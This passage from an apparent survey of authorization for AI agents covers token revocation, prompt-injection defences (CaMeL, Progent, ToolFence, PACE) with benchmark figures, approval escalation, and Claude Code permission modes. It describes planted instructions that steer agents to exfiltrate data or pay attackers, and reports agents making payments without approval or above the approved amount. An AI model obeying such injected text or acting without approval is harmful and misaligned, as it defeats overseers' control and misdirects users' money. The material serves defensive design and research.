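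Zagidulin and Caballero propose combining an identity system, which would establish the person or company at the start of the chain, with capabilities to carry the authority from there and a policy language to express the conditions. Agents would make signed requests, with the keys kept outside the agent. No existing standard joins these parts. Some companies keep keys outside the agent without adopting the rest. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites a healthcare deployment in which nine agents ran for 90 days with separate proxies handling their credentials.

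### How long a revoked grant keeps working

Suppose Priya notices at 10:05 that the checker is approving the wrong invoices and revokes its access. A separate token lets her cut off the checker alone, whereas under impersonation she would have to cut off her own account, but the revocation may not take effect at the invoice service immediately. Many services verify a token by checking its signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast and works even when that server is unavailable, but the service will accept a revoked token until it expires.

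The number of actions that can still get through is at most the agent's rate of action multiplied by the token's remaining lifetime. In an hour, a person approving one invoice a minute could make 60 more approvals, while an agent making two calls a second could make 7,200 more calls. Cutting the token's lifetime to five minutes reduces the agent's maximum to 600, but requires more frequent requests for new tokens. MCP's specification also recommends short-lived tokens, though its stated reason is to limit the damage from leaked ones, and it doesn't specify a duration.

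Another approach is to limit the number of calls a token allows. If the agent has to return to the server after 50 calls, it can make at most 50 after a revocation. Tallam summarises a proof by Parakhin that such a limit holds however fast the agent works, and reports a 120-fold reduction in unauthorised operations compared with time limits. The size of the reduction depends on the speeds and limits compared. With the figures here, the reduction is 12-fold, from 600 calls to 50.

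Delegation chains make revocation harder because revoking one token in an OAuth exchange doesn't automatically revoke the tokens derived from it. Revoking the planner's token, for example, may leave the checker's working. AgentCap's gateway checks the whole chain for revoked tokens at every use, which requires up-to-date information about each link. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, every standard they examined needs a reachable place to record or look up a revocation, and none fully settles what should happen when the network is split. KYA-OS, a capability standard with an MCP version, fails closed by treating a grant as revoked if the verifier can't reach the revocation list. This is safer for payments, but an outage of the list stops every agent that depends on it.

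Revoking an agent's access, even immediately, doesn't remove what it has already learned. If the checker read a set of contracts at 10:00 and lost access at 10:05, the contracts' contents may still be in its context, in a summary it sent to the planner and in the report the planner is writing for Priya. Tallam treats this as a separate problem, because each step was authorised when it happened but the permission expired before the work was finished.

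## CaMeL, Progent and ToolFence: deriving permissions from the user's request

Priya's chain of tokens records what authority each agent received, but somebody still had to decide that the checker needed to approve invoices but not to edit suppliers. ScopeGate and AgentCap leave such decisions to people, and ScopeGate keeps its policy out of any model's reach. That is practical when a company knows its agent's tasks in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that it is much harder for a general assistant, because a model can act as almost any program, so no fixed set of permissions suits all its tasks. The user directing it may also know nothing about security.

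Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tool that sends email. An agent needs the tool to send Alice an update, but if the task is only to summarise unread messages, the same permission lets an attacker use a planted instruction to send data out. The same policy therefore can't suit both tasks.

CaMeL, Progent and ToolFence derive permissions from the user's request, before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. All three assume the request can be trusted.

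### CaMeL: two models and an interpreter

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presented CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main parts. A privileged model reads the request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

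Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting. His address is in the meeting notes." The privileged model might write this program:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting-notes")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("Document Bob asked for", notes)
document = read_file(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

CaMeL's privileged model writes all five lines of the program before anything opens the notes, and it never sees what they contain. An instruction planted in the notes to delete the user's calendar has no effect, because the program has no line that deletes anything and the quarantined model cannot add one. The planted text can still make the quarantined model return a wrong value, such as a stranger's address instead of Bob's.

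To limit that damage, the interpreter attaches two labels to every value. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" records who may see it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, although they describe data rather than granting a power as Hardy's tickets do. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the labels on the arguments. One possible policy allows an email only if the recipient may already read the attached document. This policy would block an email to the stranger's address. It would also block one to Bob if he doesn't have access yet, which may be why he asked for the document.

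In CaMeL, only the program comes from the user's request. Developers write the policies for each tool in ordinary code, so CaMeL reduces the work of writing policy but doesn't remove it.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's designers report in the revised version of their paper that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the security result as eliminating nearly all the benchmark's attacks.

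Later reruns of CaMeL mostly found strong security but often a larger loss of useful work. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against the released code, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody attacked it. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured a fall in completed tasks from 86.6% to 64.9% with Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 77.3% to 73.2% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, found weaker security on two of three model families, where the most effective group of attacks succeeded 28.14% and 36.09% of the time, compared with 0.32% on the third. These differences suggest that the results depend heavily on how an experimenter connects CaMeL to a model and a benchmark.

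An attack success rate can also be low because the agent did very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which both the attack on CaMeL and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping, often after only printing what it had retrieved.

Some of the lost tasks fail because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of that output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add these descriptions to every tool in its two benchmarks. It describes this as a modest, one-time job.

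The policies also prevent some tasks from being completed. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo with Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL and their own extension both blocked 17 of the 97 tasks. Another 22 failed under both because the program did not do what the user wanted. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

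### Following data through a program

Labels protect data only if they track every way one value can influence another. Copying is easy to track, but a program can also reveal a secret by which branch it takes. If a program sets a flag only when a balance is below some threshold, anyone who sees the flag learns something about the balance. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can leave such a flag unlabelled when the program skips the branch that would have changed it. They also found that CaMeL's tracking does not cover the ordinary code around its interpreter.

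Their alternative is a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that data with a restricted label cannot affect results without that label, although it may affect whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. The proof covers how the language tracks labels, but not whether the data was labelled correctly.

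Writing the program in advance also lets software examine it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, does this for rules about the order of steps. In their security-centre example, the agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL checks each call only as it happens, so a plan with no approval step would run until it tried to disconnect the computer. CaMeLoT finds the missing step before the program runs and returns the offending sequence to the privileged model for repair. It could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The others depend at least partly on facts unknown until the program runs, such as who currently has access to a file.

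### Progent: rules that can shrink on their own

Progent puts a policy between the agent and its tools without otherwise changing how the agent works. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. Rules that forbid take precedence over rules that allow, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A model writes the initial policy from the request and the list of tools, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice headed "TODOs for the week" says. The initial policy allows only a search for that email, and three changes might follow:

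| What the agent has just read | Proposed change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's email, asking for a summary of recent messages on Slack | Allow reading recent emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | Expansion |
| The user's Slack name, "alice" | Allow posts only to "alice" | Narrowing |
| Recent emails, one with a planted instruction to forward the inbox | Allow sending email | Expansion |

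Progent classifies each policy change with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ narrows *P* when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). The solver looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, so a misled model cannot expand the agent's permissions on its own.

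The solver cannot distinguish legitimate expansions from harmful ones. Alice's email and the planted instruction both lead to a request for more tools, so whoever approves the request has to judge whether it is legitimate. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes were expansions.

Progent's headline result there, 1.0% attack success, comes from runs that approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, but it also means the result does not depend on the solver's guarantee. When the initial policy was kept fixed, the attack success rate was 2.5%, against 39.9% with no defence, so most of the protection came from the policy the model wrote from the request alone. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion.

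### ToolFence: a contract and a Petri net

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, also start with a model that sees only the request and a fixed list of tools. The model writes a contract stating which tools the task needs, how many times the agent may use each, and where each argument may come from:

- An exact argument must equal a value in the request or in a trusted record.
- A derived argument must appear in a specified output of a specified tool, such as the payee field of a bill the user named.
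- The agent may choose a free argument.

ToolFence's controller fills in each tool's type of effect, such as "financial", from its own records, so the model cannot label a payment as a harmless lookup.

A Petri net then enforces the contract. A Petri net is a model of a process, made up of places that hold tokens and transitions that represent events. A transition can fire only if every place leading into it holds a token. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. Suppose a task has three steps, and the net begins with one token in "start" and one in "payment permission":

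| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bill | Start | Bill read |
| Pay the bill | Bill read and payment permission | Paid |
| Email the receipt | Paid | Finished |

If the agent tries to pay before reading the bill, the payment cannot fire because "bill read" is empty. The agent cannot pay twice because "payment permission" is empty after the first payment.

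Plain tokens control the order and number of steps but not who receives a payment. ToolFence therefore uses a coloured Petri net, whose tokens carry data, and adds guards that check conditions on that data. In Li, Cao and Xiao's example, the permission token allows one payment of $100 to BillPay. An agent misled by a tool's output proposes paying $100 to Mallory instead, and the guard blocks the payment because the recipients differ. Tool outputs go into a separate evidence place and can supply a value for a derived argument, but never create a permission.

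When a task needs a step that the contract omitted, ToolFence sends the proposed call to another isolated model, which may add a permission for it. This again gives untrusted text some influence over permissions, because the agent proposing the call has been reading that text.

On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut attack success from 21.2% to 0%, while task completion in the absence of attacks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed 43.1% of tasks. In a subset of 200 cases, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. ToolFence was much less effective on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their influence over many records in a long task. It cut attack success from 76.3% to 29.4%, and Li, Cao and Xiao attribute some of the remaining successful attacks to the reviewing model approving permissions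 that were too broad.

On the ASB benchmark with Llama 3.3 70B, removing only ToolFence's checks on arguments raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing only the reviewing model left attack success about the same, at 4.8%, but reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

In a further test, the full set of checks accepted five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. A system that derives its permissions from the request has no basis for refusing such a payment.

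### PACE: which checks do the work?

CaMeL tracks data flow, while ToolFence compares each call with what the user authorised. PACE does both, so it can help compare the two approaches. Its path check looks for and cuts routes by which protected or untrusted data could reach a harmful action. Its effect check tests what a call would do against permissions that a deterministic procedure derives from the user's request. A third part, boundary adaptation, changes how the system carries out a decision so that fewer calls are refused.

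Li, Wang and colleagues ran the same 1,167 cases under all eight combinations of these parts, with the model Qwen-3.8-27B. Six of the combinations show the pattern. PASB is another attack benchmark, and MCPTox tests poisoned tool descriptions:

| Parts in use | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDojo: tasks completed | PASB: attacks succeeding | MCPTox: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% | 42.2% |
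| Path check | 0% | 13.6% | 31.0% | 78.4% |
| Effect check | 0% | 64.6% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3% | 76.8% | 41.4% | 0.8% |
| Effect check and adaptation | 0% | 66.2% | 0% | 1.6% |
| All three | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 2.3% |

The effect check provides most of the security. The path check also stops every AgentDojo attack, but largely by preventing the agent from completing its tasks. Adding it to the other two parts makes little difference, and Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination has no demonstrated security advantage of its own. In ToolFence's ablation, the argument checks likewise mattered most. An effect check still needs some record of where an argument came from, so these results do not show that tracking data is useless. PACE's effect check also combines several mechanisms, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributes.

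Even with the full system, task completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3% on selected cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require agents to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The loss on the complete benchmark was under three percentage points, so its size depends on which cases are selected. Still, any system that derives permissions from the user's request can be expected to have this difficulty, because the request does not contain everything the task will need.

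### Wrong without an attacker

A model that never reads untrusted text can still write a bad policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that systems which translate ordinary language into policy usually rely on a single unvalidated model call. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that converted written access rules into policy code in one attempt, and found that 62.5% of the policies meant to deny an action were wrong. Among rules that depended on who owned a resource, 60% lost that condition and so gave access to people who should not have had it. The single attempt was the baseline for a more careful method, and the test used an organisation's written rules rather than a user's request, so the rates may not apply to Progent or ToolFence.

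Sharma and colleagues tested the objection more directly. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they generated calls that the task needed and calls that it did not, then recorded which ones each system would allow. They weighted the unneeded calls by potential harm, so that an open bank transfer counted for more than an open calendar lookup. These are the results with Sonnet 5 writing Progent's policies and CaMeL's programs, next to two reference points:

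| System | Unneeded authority left open | Needed calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of needed tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% |
| Exact arguments, taken from the benchmark's solutions | 0.2% | 91% |

Progent and CaMeL are much tighter than a list of tools, but they leave open over 40 times as much unneeded authority as the exact rules do. The difference between them on this measure is too small to be meaningful. AgentDojo's code confirms only 27% of the labels, and the rest follow from Sharma and colleagues' rules about what a task needs.

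One task shows why the gap is hard to close. A user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice, which announces an increase of 100. The standing order is for 1,100, so the right amount is 1,200. Progent allowed that change, but also a change to 0 or 0.01. CaMeL refused all of them, including the correct one. The figure 1,200 is not in the request, so a policy written from the request alone must either leave the amount open or block the task. Sharma and colleagues did not test ToolFence, but a derived argument would not solve this case either, because the agent has to calculate the total and no tool's output contains it.

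The usual argument for these systems is that isolation stops an attacker from influencing the policy. This prevents the attacker from choosing the policy's mistakes, but not from finding them. Sharma and colleagues checked the calls that AgentDojo's attacks depend on, and found that Progent would have allowed every call needed for 34 of 609 attacks, and CaMeL for 16. Whether those attacks succeed then depends on the agent's model. In Progent and ToolFence, isolation is complete only at the start, because both let later events lead to new permissions.

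People also make mistakes when they write policies, though the limited evidence favours carefully written ones. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), Progent with hand-written policies blocked every attack in the environments available for testing. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway with fixed rules. In a replay of the AgentDojo benchmark's own solutions, it blocked 523 of 588 attacker goals and kept 91 of 97 tasks possible. Five of the six tasks it wrongly blocked required the agent to invite somebody whose email address was on a web page. Hand-written rules therefore have the same problem as derived ones when a task needs a value from an untrusted source.

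The two kinds of policy can work together. Progent lets an organisation write fixed rules that apply before the model's, and the model cannot restore a call that those rules forbid. In *ActGov* (2026), a model only drafts the policy, and the system deploys it after a solver finds no way for it to violate stated requirements. Both arrangements still need somebody to get the fixed rules or requirements right, because deterministic enforcement is not necessarily correct, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out.

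Privileged operations still need a fixed rule. For example, a shop could let a model read a complaint and decide which order the agent may refund, but the shop's own rule would still send large refunds to a supervisor, whatever permissions the model wrote.

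## VeriWeave Govern and execution grants: holding an action until its escalation is resolved

A shop that has a supervisor review large refunds needs software that identifies those refunds and holds each one until the supervisor responds. ScopeGate and AgentCap cannot do this because they only allow or refuse a call. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a checkpoint between agents and their tools that can also return "review", which sends the action to a person.

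### How VeriWeave Govern decides

The organisation writes the rules. Each rule applies to certain requests, carries a decision (allow, review or deny) and may require evidence of a particular type, such as an order record. For a request *x*, let *Q*(*x*) be the set of rules that match it. Let *G*(*x*) be 1 if the request comes with all the evidence those rules require, and 0 if it does not. The decision is:

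1. Deny, if any rule in *Q*(*x*) denies.
2. Otherwise review, if a rule in *Q*(*x*) asks for review, if *G*(*x*) = 0, or if *Q*(*x*) is empty.
3. Otherwise allow.

Suppose the shop has three rules for card refunds. It allows refunds of up to £200 with a current order record, reviews refunds above £200, and denies any refund to a card other than the one that paid. Four requests then come out as follows:

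| Request | Matching rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £40 to the card that paid, with the order record | Allow | Allow |
| £40 to the card that paid, without the order record | Allow | Review |
| £300 to the card that paid, with the order record | Review | Review |
| £300 to a different card, with the order record | Review, deny | Deny |

A request to refund a customer in gift vouchers matches none of these rules, so it also goes to review. ScopeGate would refuse it. Neither system lets the voucher refund run automatically, but review takes somebody's time and allows them to approve an unusual, legitimate request.

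Because a denial always overrides a permission, the order of the rules does not matter, and nobody can cancel a prohibition by adding a permission. This is harder to implement than it sounds. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues 30 decisions in the design of a harness, the program that runs an agent. One of Joshi's requirements is that refusals come before everything else, but tests showed that Joshi's own harness did not meet it.

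VeriWeave requires specific types of evidence, so ten weak documents cannot replace one missing order record. A small statistical model scores each document on features such as its authority and signature, and VeriWeave accepts those above a threshold. The final decision follows fixed rules but depends on that learned score. VeriWeave also checks for documents that contradict each other. The evidence should come straight from the organisation's records, because an agent that chose what to submit could leave out the unfavourable document.

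Some actions go to review even with perfect evidence. A software release may arrive with an approved ticket, test results and a rollback plan, which show that somebody prepared the release but not that an accountable person accepted it.

### How often it asks without need

On 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave made the right decision 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action that it should have held or denied. The benchmark's answer key uses the same ideas about evidence and review as VeriWeave, so these results mostly show that the code follows the design.

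Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also removed one control at a time. Without the evidence check, VeriWeave wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases. The figure was 21.2% when denials no longer took priority, 12.8% when unmatched requests no longer went to review, and 8.9% without the review rules. Each control therefore prevents some of these errors, though the percentages depend on how many cases of each type the benchmark contains.

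A smaller test compared VeriWeave's decisions with human judgements. Two annotators independently judged 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one: 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave allowed nothing that the annotators would have reviewed or denied, but it sent 30 of their 80 allowable cases to review, so 60% of its 50 reviews were unnecessary. OPA and Cedar, two general-purpose policy engines, also made 30 such errors under equivalent policies, which suggests that the policy caused them, not the engine.

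The language model Gemma 4 31B agreed with the annotators on 146 cases and, like VeriWeave, allowed nothing that they would have stopped. In three of its four errors, it sent an action to review that the annotators would have denied. But the annotators would have stopped only 70 of the actions, so the true rate at which either system wrongly allows such actions could still be about 4%.

### The five states of an escalation

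A decision to review is useful only if the action then stays on hold. An escalation can work as a state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them:

| State | Possible next states | May the action run? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Approved, refused, expired | No |
| Approved | Used, refused, expired | Yes, once |
| Refused | None | No |
| Expired | None | No |
| Used | None | No, it has already run |

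An approved request becomes refused if the supervisor withdraws the approval before the refund runs. The rule against running an action with an unresolved escalation already covers pending and refused requests. The other two states ensure that an old approval lapses and that each approval permits only one refund. The state machine is also small enough for software to check exhaustively.

Current models do not reliably wait for approval on their own. In *Bank-World* (2026), Rupawalla tested four of them on simulated banking work where some payments needed approval through a queue. In the nine tasks audited for compliance with this requirement, 255 attempts made such a payment, and 41 of those broke the requirement. In 31 of the 41, the agent acted without approval, and in the other ten it paid an amount other than the approved one. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 after reading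 that its revised request was still pending, when the bank had authorised only $43,650. Grok 4.7 had no violations in 67 attempts, so it was possible to follow the requirement. The simulated payment tools evidently accepted calls without consulting the queue, and a check in those tools would have stopped all 41 violations.

Running the action and marking the approval as used have to be one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of an agent could both find the approval unused and make the same payment. In *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in 100 trials. In each trial, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same single-use permission, and exactly one succeeded.

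Their test payment took place inside the program that kept the record. A real payment goes to another company's server, so paying and updating the shop's database usually cannot be done as one indivisible step. *HGC* (2026), a design for keeping control of agents when a company changes providers, uses up the right to send a request immediately before sending it. A crash at that moment may lose the payment but cannot duplicate it. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the payment arrived, *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) would keep the money reserved until the bank has reconciled its records.

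### Why silence counts as refusal

A supervisor may fail to answer because they are asleep, the message never arrived, or 200 other requests are ahead of it. None of these reasons has anything to do with whether the refund is right. If the system treated silence as consent, it would approve every pending action whenever messaging failed.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents as they run, makes denial the default when a deferred action times out and forbids letting the action run. *Right to History* also treats a timeout as a rejection. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose whether to end the action or keep holding it. In *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, a timeout escalates the case further but gives nobody the authority to release the payment.

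Joshi objects to automatic denial because the software then answers for the person. Four of the five harnesses in Joshi's comparison wait indefinitely. A separate "expired" state meets most of Joshi's objection because, although the refund stays blocked, the record shows that nobody refused it and the agent may ask again. If nobody is available to answer, as in an overnight job, Joshi wants the harness to refuse immediately and give a reason, because waiting would only stall the work.

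### Making a refusal last

After a refusal, the agent still has an unfinished task, so it may propose the same refund under a new request number or hand the task to a sub-agent. A system that records refusals only by request number would treat either as a new request, and a second supervisor might approve it without knowing about the refusal.

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore defines a refusal by the effect it denies. While the refusal stands, that effect must not occur, even if the agent later reverses it. For the shop, refusing a £300 refund on an order would block that refund whichever agent asks and whichever tool it uses. *Bounded Agents* offers a way to extend this to sub-agents. The infrastructure keeps one record of earlier actions and remaining budgets for the whole delegation chain and checks it before every action. Starting a new sub-agent does not reset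 the record or raise any limit.

A refusal should not be permanent if the facts change. If the customer later sends a photo of the damage, the supervisor should see a new request with the earlier refusal attached. To do this, the software has to recognise that both requests would have the same effect, which is easy for refunds on a numbered order but much harder for two differently written programs.

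When an action is refused, Joshi advises telling the model who or what refused it and that it did not run, because a bare "denied" may invite retries. It is an open question whether models then stop trying, so Joshi also considers ending the agent's turn after several refusals.

### What can change after approval

Suppose a supervisor approves a £300 refund at noon and the agent issues it at three. In the meantime the agent might change the amount, somebody might edit the customer's account details, or the shop might lower its refund limit. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

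The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a related flaw, since patched, in the coding agent Claude Code. In versions before 1.0.111, code from an untrusted project could run before the user had accepted the trust dialog.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the tool's name and arguments when it asks for approval and later resumes from that copy, so the amount cannot change in between. This solves part of the problem, but the saved call may no longer be permitted when it resumes. *Faramesh* (2026) treats approval as a new fact and evaluates the action again before authorising execution. *Right to History* reruns its checks on an approved action, except for the rule that caused the hold, because the agent's permissions may have changed.

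These repeated checks should be able to cancel an approval but never a refusal. LangChain's middleware breaks this rule when a developer's test depends on a running total.

### Tying approval to one exact action

Wu and colleagues specify what an approval has to cover. In their example, a company's treasury asks for a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to Alice. The agent proposes one fully specified action, a transfer of 7,500 USDC from a named account to "beneficiary-alice" on a named network, with a fee of at most 25 units. Software puts this action into a standard form and computes its fingerprint.

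The software then checks the action against two policies. The root policy sets a limit of 10,000. The operational policy, which can only add to the root policy's restrictions, lowers the limit to 9,000. The software also needs current evidence that Alice is an approved recipient, that the account has enough money and that enough people have approved the action. If the action meets all these requirements, the software can issue an execution grant, a single-use permission for the action with that fingerprint.

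When the agent tries to use the grant, the enforcement point checks these conditions again:

| Change since the decision | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The transfer runs and uses up the grant |
| The recipient is now Bob | Refused, because the fingerprint differs |
| The approval has expired | Refused |
| Either policy has a new version | Refused, even if the new version would allow the transfer |
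| The account's recorded state has changed | Refused |
| The agent has already used the grant | Refused |

This is much stricter than AgentCap's token, which contains neither the recipient nor the amount. It may also interrupt legitimate work, because the recorded state in the example includes a version number for the account's ledger, so an unrelated payment would presumably invalidate the grant. The approvers might not have to answer again, because their approval is part of the evidence, and software can repeat the decision while that evidence is current.

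The fingerprint covers only what is in the action. If another system looks up the account number for "beneficiary-alice" at payment time, someone could change that entry and redirect the money without changing the fingerprint. Wu and colleagues require the action to include every value that affects the outcome, so in a real deployment the action would need to contain the account number itself.

The small implementation of VeriWeave Govern gave the expected result in all 49 fixed tests, of which 34 tested decisions and 15 tested changes and grant states. It covers one type of payment and simulates the effect. A grant gives no protection if the agent can reach the payment service by another route, for example with a spare token like the one at PocketOS.

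### Evidence from other parties

A supervisor may approve exactly the right transfer because the agent has given them wrong information. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a hub that requires signed statements, called attestations, from independent sources. The agent collects them but cannot forge them:

1. The agent tells the hub which action it wants. The hub returns a random identifier and a list of the attestations it needs.
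2. The agent asks each source to check one condition. The source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub verifies the signatures, rejects anything missing, expired or meant for another request, and applies a fixed policy to the rest.
4. If the policy allows the action, the hub performs it or gives the agent a narrow token for it.

For a software release, the attestations come from the testing system, the code review system and a security scanner. The example policy requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious vulnerabilities. For a prescription, the attestations come from the patient's record, a drug interaction check and a licence register. The shop could require its warehouse to attest that it had received the broken kettle, which would make it harder for a customer to lie about it.

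A signature proves which source made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. The facts may also change after the source checks them, and Salfeld-Nebgen says the expiry time leaves this risk "bounded, not eliminated". The sample attestation from the testing system doesn't name a software version, so the code could change between the test and the release unless the hub ties the identifier to an exact version, as an execution grant would. Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept but reports no measurements of delay or cost.

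### The review load

Approvals use people's time. Chen (2026), in *AITH*, a protocol for delegating authority to AI agents, reports a simulation of 100,000 operations. The table applies its rates to a company whose agents propose 1,000 actions a day:

| Outcome | Share in the simulation | Actions a day (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a person | 79.5% | 795 |
| Goes to a person | 6.1% | 61 |
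| Blocked | 14.4% | 144 |

One person could manage 61 reviews, which would take just over five hours at five minutes each. The same person could answer at most 96 requests in an eight-hour day. If the agents proposed 2,000 actions, 122 requests would arrive and 26 would go unanswered. Because an unanswered request counts as refused, none of those 26 actions would run, even the legitimate ones.

These numbers are only illustrative, because a real company's rates would depend on its policy and on what its agents do. The simulation's rates also do not show how many of the escalated or blocked operations were harmless. If 60% of reviews were needless, as in VeriWeave's comparison with people, about 37 of the 61 daily requests would waste the reviewer's time.

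Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that overloaded teams may bypass the checkpoint or approve requests mechanically. They recommend measuring needless reviews and waiting times, and first running the system without enforcement to see which actions it would hold. How well people review requests even at a manageable load is a separate problem.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) suggests that people approve rules instead of individual actions. A supervisor who has approved every £220 refund for a month could raise the limit for automatic refunds to £250. This saves work but removes the supervisor's check on each of those refunds. Only the supervisor may make the change. Joshi requires any "always allow" setting to be in a file that the model cannot write to.

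### Stalled work, emergencies and the right to decide

*Agent-First Tool API* gives an agent a reference number for a pending request and lets it do other tasks until the answer arrives. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* requires anything that depends on the held action to wait too. The shop's agent could help another customer, but it could not yet email the first customer to confirm the refund. If too many actions are waiting in one session, the system denies further ones.

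Waiting can cause harm, for example while a fraudster is emptying an account. But turning off approvals in an emergency would recreate the situation at AWS, where engineers reportedly did not need the usual second approval. Wu and colleagues instead require any safe mode to have its own list of permitted actions and rules for entering and leaving it. The shop could let its agent suspend all payouts without approval, because a person can easily resume them, but still require approval for payments. The policy should name who may override a hold, and each override should cover one action, expire quickly and leave a record for somebody else to examine.

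The number of approvers can depend on the stakes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* divides actions into those that need no approval, those that need one person's approval and those that need two people's. For example, a trading agent needs a person's approval for orders above $20,000. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a firewall change that would open a company's network to the whole internet goes to a group of validators and a person, and a security validator can veto it.

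*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* gives every held payment a responsible role, a deputy and deadlines, so that a case doesn't stall because one employee is on holiday. Sensitive cases can also require an independent reviewer, which would prevent the person who started the work from approving it alone.

The system also has to match each answer to the right request. Joshi recommends giving every request its own identifier and rejecting answers to requests that are unknown, already answered or withdrawn. Otherwise a supervisor's "yes" to a £20 refund could release a £300 one that arrived a moment later. Joshi's rules also never count a message from another agent as a person's consent, so they would not allow LlamaIndex's suggestion that another agent could confirm a call.

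## Claude Code: whether people or a classifier should review risky actions

Holding an action for approval helps only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. Anthropic has published detailed figures on this for Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent used to ask the user by default to approve every file change and command. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, reviews risky actions instead of the user.

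Auto mode began as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team, would use it from 14 August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, though unattended runs still start with manual approval. Users can choose among six modes:

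| Mode | What happens to an action |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user before most edits, commands and network requests |
| Accept edits | File changes and common file commands run without a prompt inside the project folder |
| Plan | The agent proposes a plan and normally can't edit code until the user approves it |
| Auto | The classifier reviews actions that could do harm |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that would need a prompt |
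| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs unchecked, though fixed prohibitions still apply |

### How auto mode reaches a decision

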